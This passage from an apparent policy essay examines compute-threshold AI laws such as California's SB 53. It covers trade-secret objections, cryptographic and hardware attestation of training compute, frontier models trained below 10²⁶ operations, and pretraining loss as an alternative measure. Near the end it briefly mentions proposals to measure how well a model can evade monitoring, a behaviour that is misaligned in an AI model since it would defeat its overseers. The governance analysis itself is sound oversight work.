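Developers object that these records would reveal trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a rival's token count, data mix and chip-hours, and a foreign government could learn even more. California's SB 53 exempts some documents from public-records requests, including incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use. The exemption does not explicitly cover training records, so a law that required them would need its own exemption.

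The usual reply is that a regulator needs very few of the details. A developer could commit to the full record with a Merkle root, disclose only the total, and open selected segments to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' blueprint for zero-knowledge proofs works, the developer could eventually prove the total without opening any segments. These methods still reveal the total, which some companies also consider secret.

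Hardware evidence also makes everybody dependent on a few chip makers. This is awkward for a domestic regulator and may be unacceptable between countries. China would have little reason to accept a treaty in which an American company's signing key certified American compliance. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They suggest physical inspection or rerunning computations in a data centre that all parties trust, though they say the second would be very difficult. For a company that rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing records are a cheaper second source of evidence.

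Cost is the weakest of the three objections for the largest developers. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 400 trillion operations per second per chip, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Signing segments and logging chip-hours would cost very little by comparison, and a replay audit of a compute claim can avoid the expense of exactly repeatable training. The burden would be heavier for a small company that modifies models, but a ceiling based on chip-hours, like the one for Alder's fine-tune, should usually be enough to show that the company is exempt.

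### Frontier models below the threshold

A more serious problem for these laws is that training compute may no longer identify the models they are meant to cover. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, stated that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributed much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure includes post-training such as reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post.

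SB 53 does not count a model that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, so a company could in principle release a leading model without California requiring a transparency report on it. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, since Kaplan wrote "most" and not "all". The EU's lower threshold would cover any of these models that used more than 10²⁵ operations.

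Kaplan's statement is also an example of a compute claim that outsiders can't check. If public estimates were too high, a regulator relying on them would have put some models on the wrong side of the compute threshold. A signed total for each model, with the supporting chip-hours, would at least give an embedded evaluator a specific figure to test.

California could lower its threshold, but smaller runs are easier to hide. At 10²⁵ operations, a 90-day run needs only about 3,200 H100s. In a post, backslashN raises the same concern about treaties, which mostly assume that dangerous training needs clusters large enough to monitor. Better algorithms may make that assumption false, even if every large data centre keeps perfect records.

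OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, as one basis for shared limits. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. A developer could also attest to its model's loss, or use a method like Liang and colleagues' to prove it on text chosen by an auditor. But companies currently measure loss on different datasets, and it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning.

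That omission is large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of the finished model's capabilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

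Under such a system, a compute threshold could still determine which developers have to keep detailed training records, while regulators test the finished model to decide how dangerous it is. Developers just below the threshold would need to keep enough records to show that they are below it.
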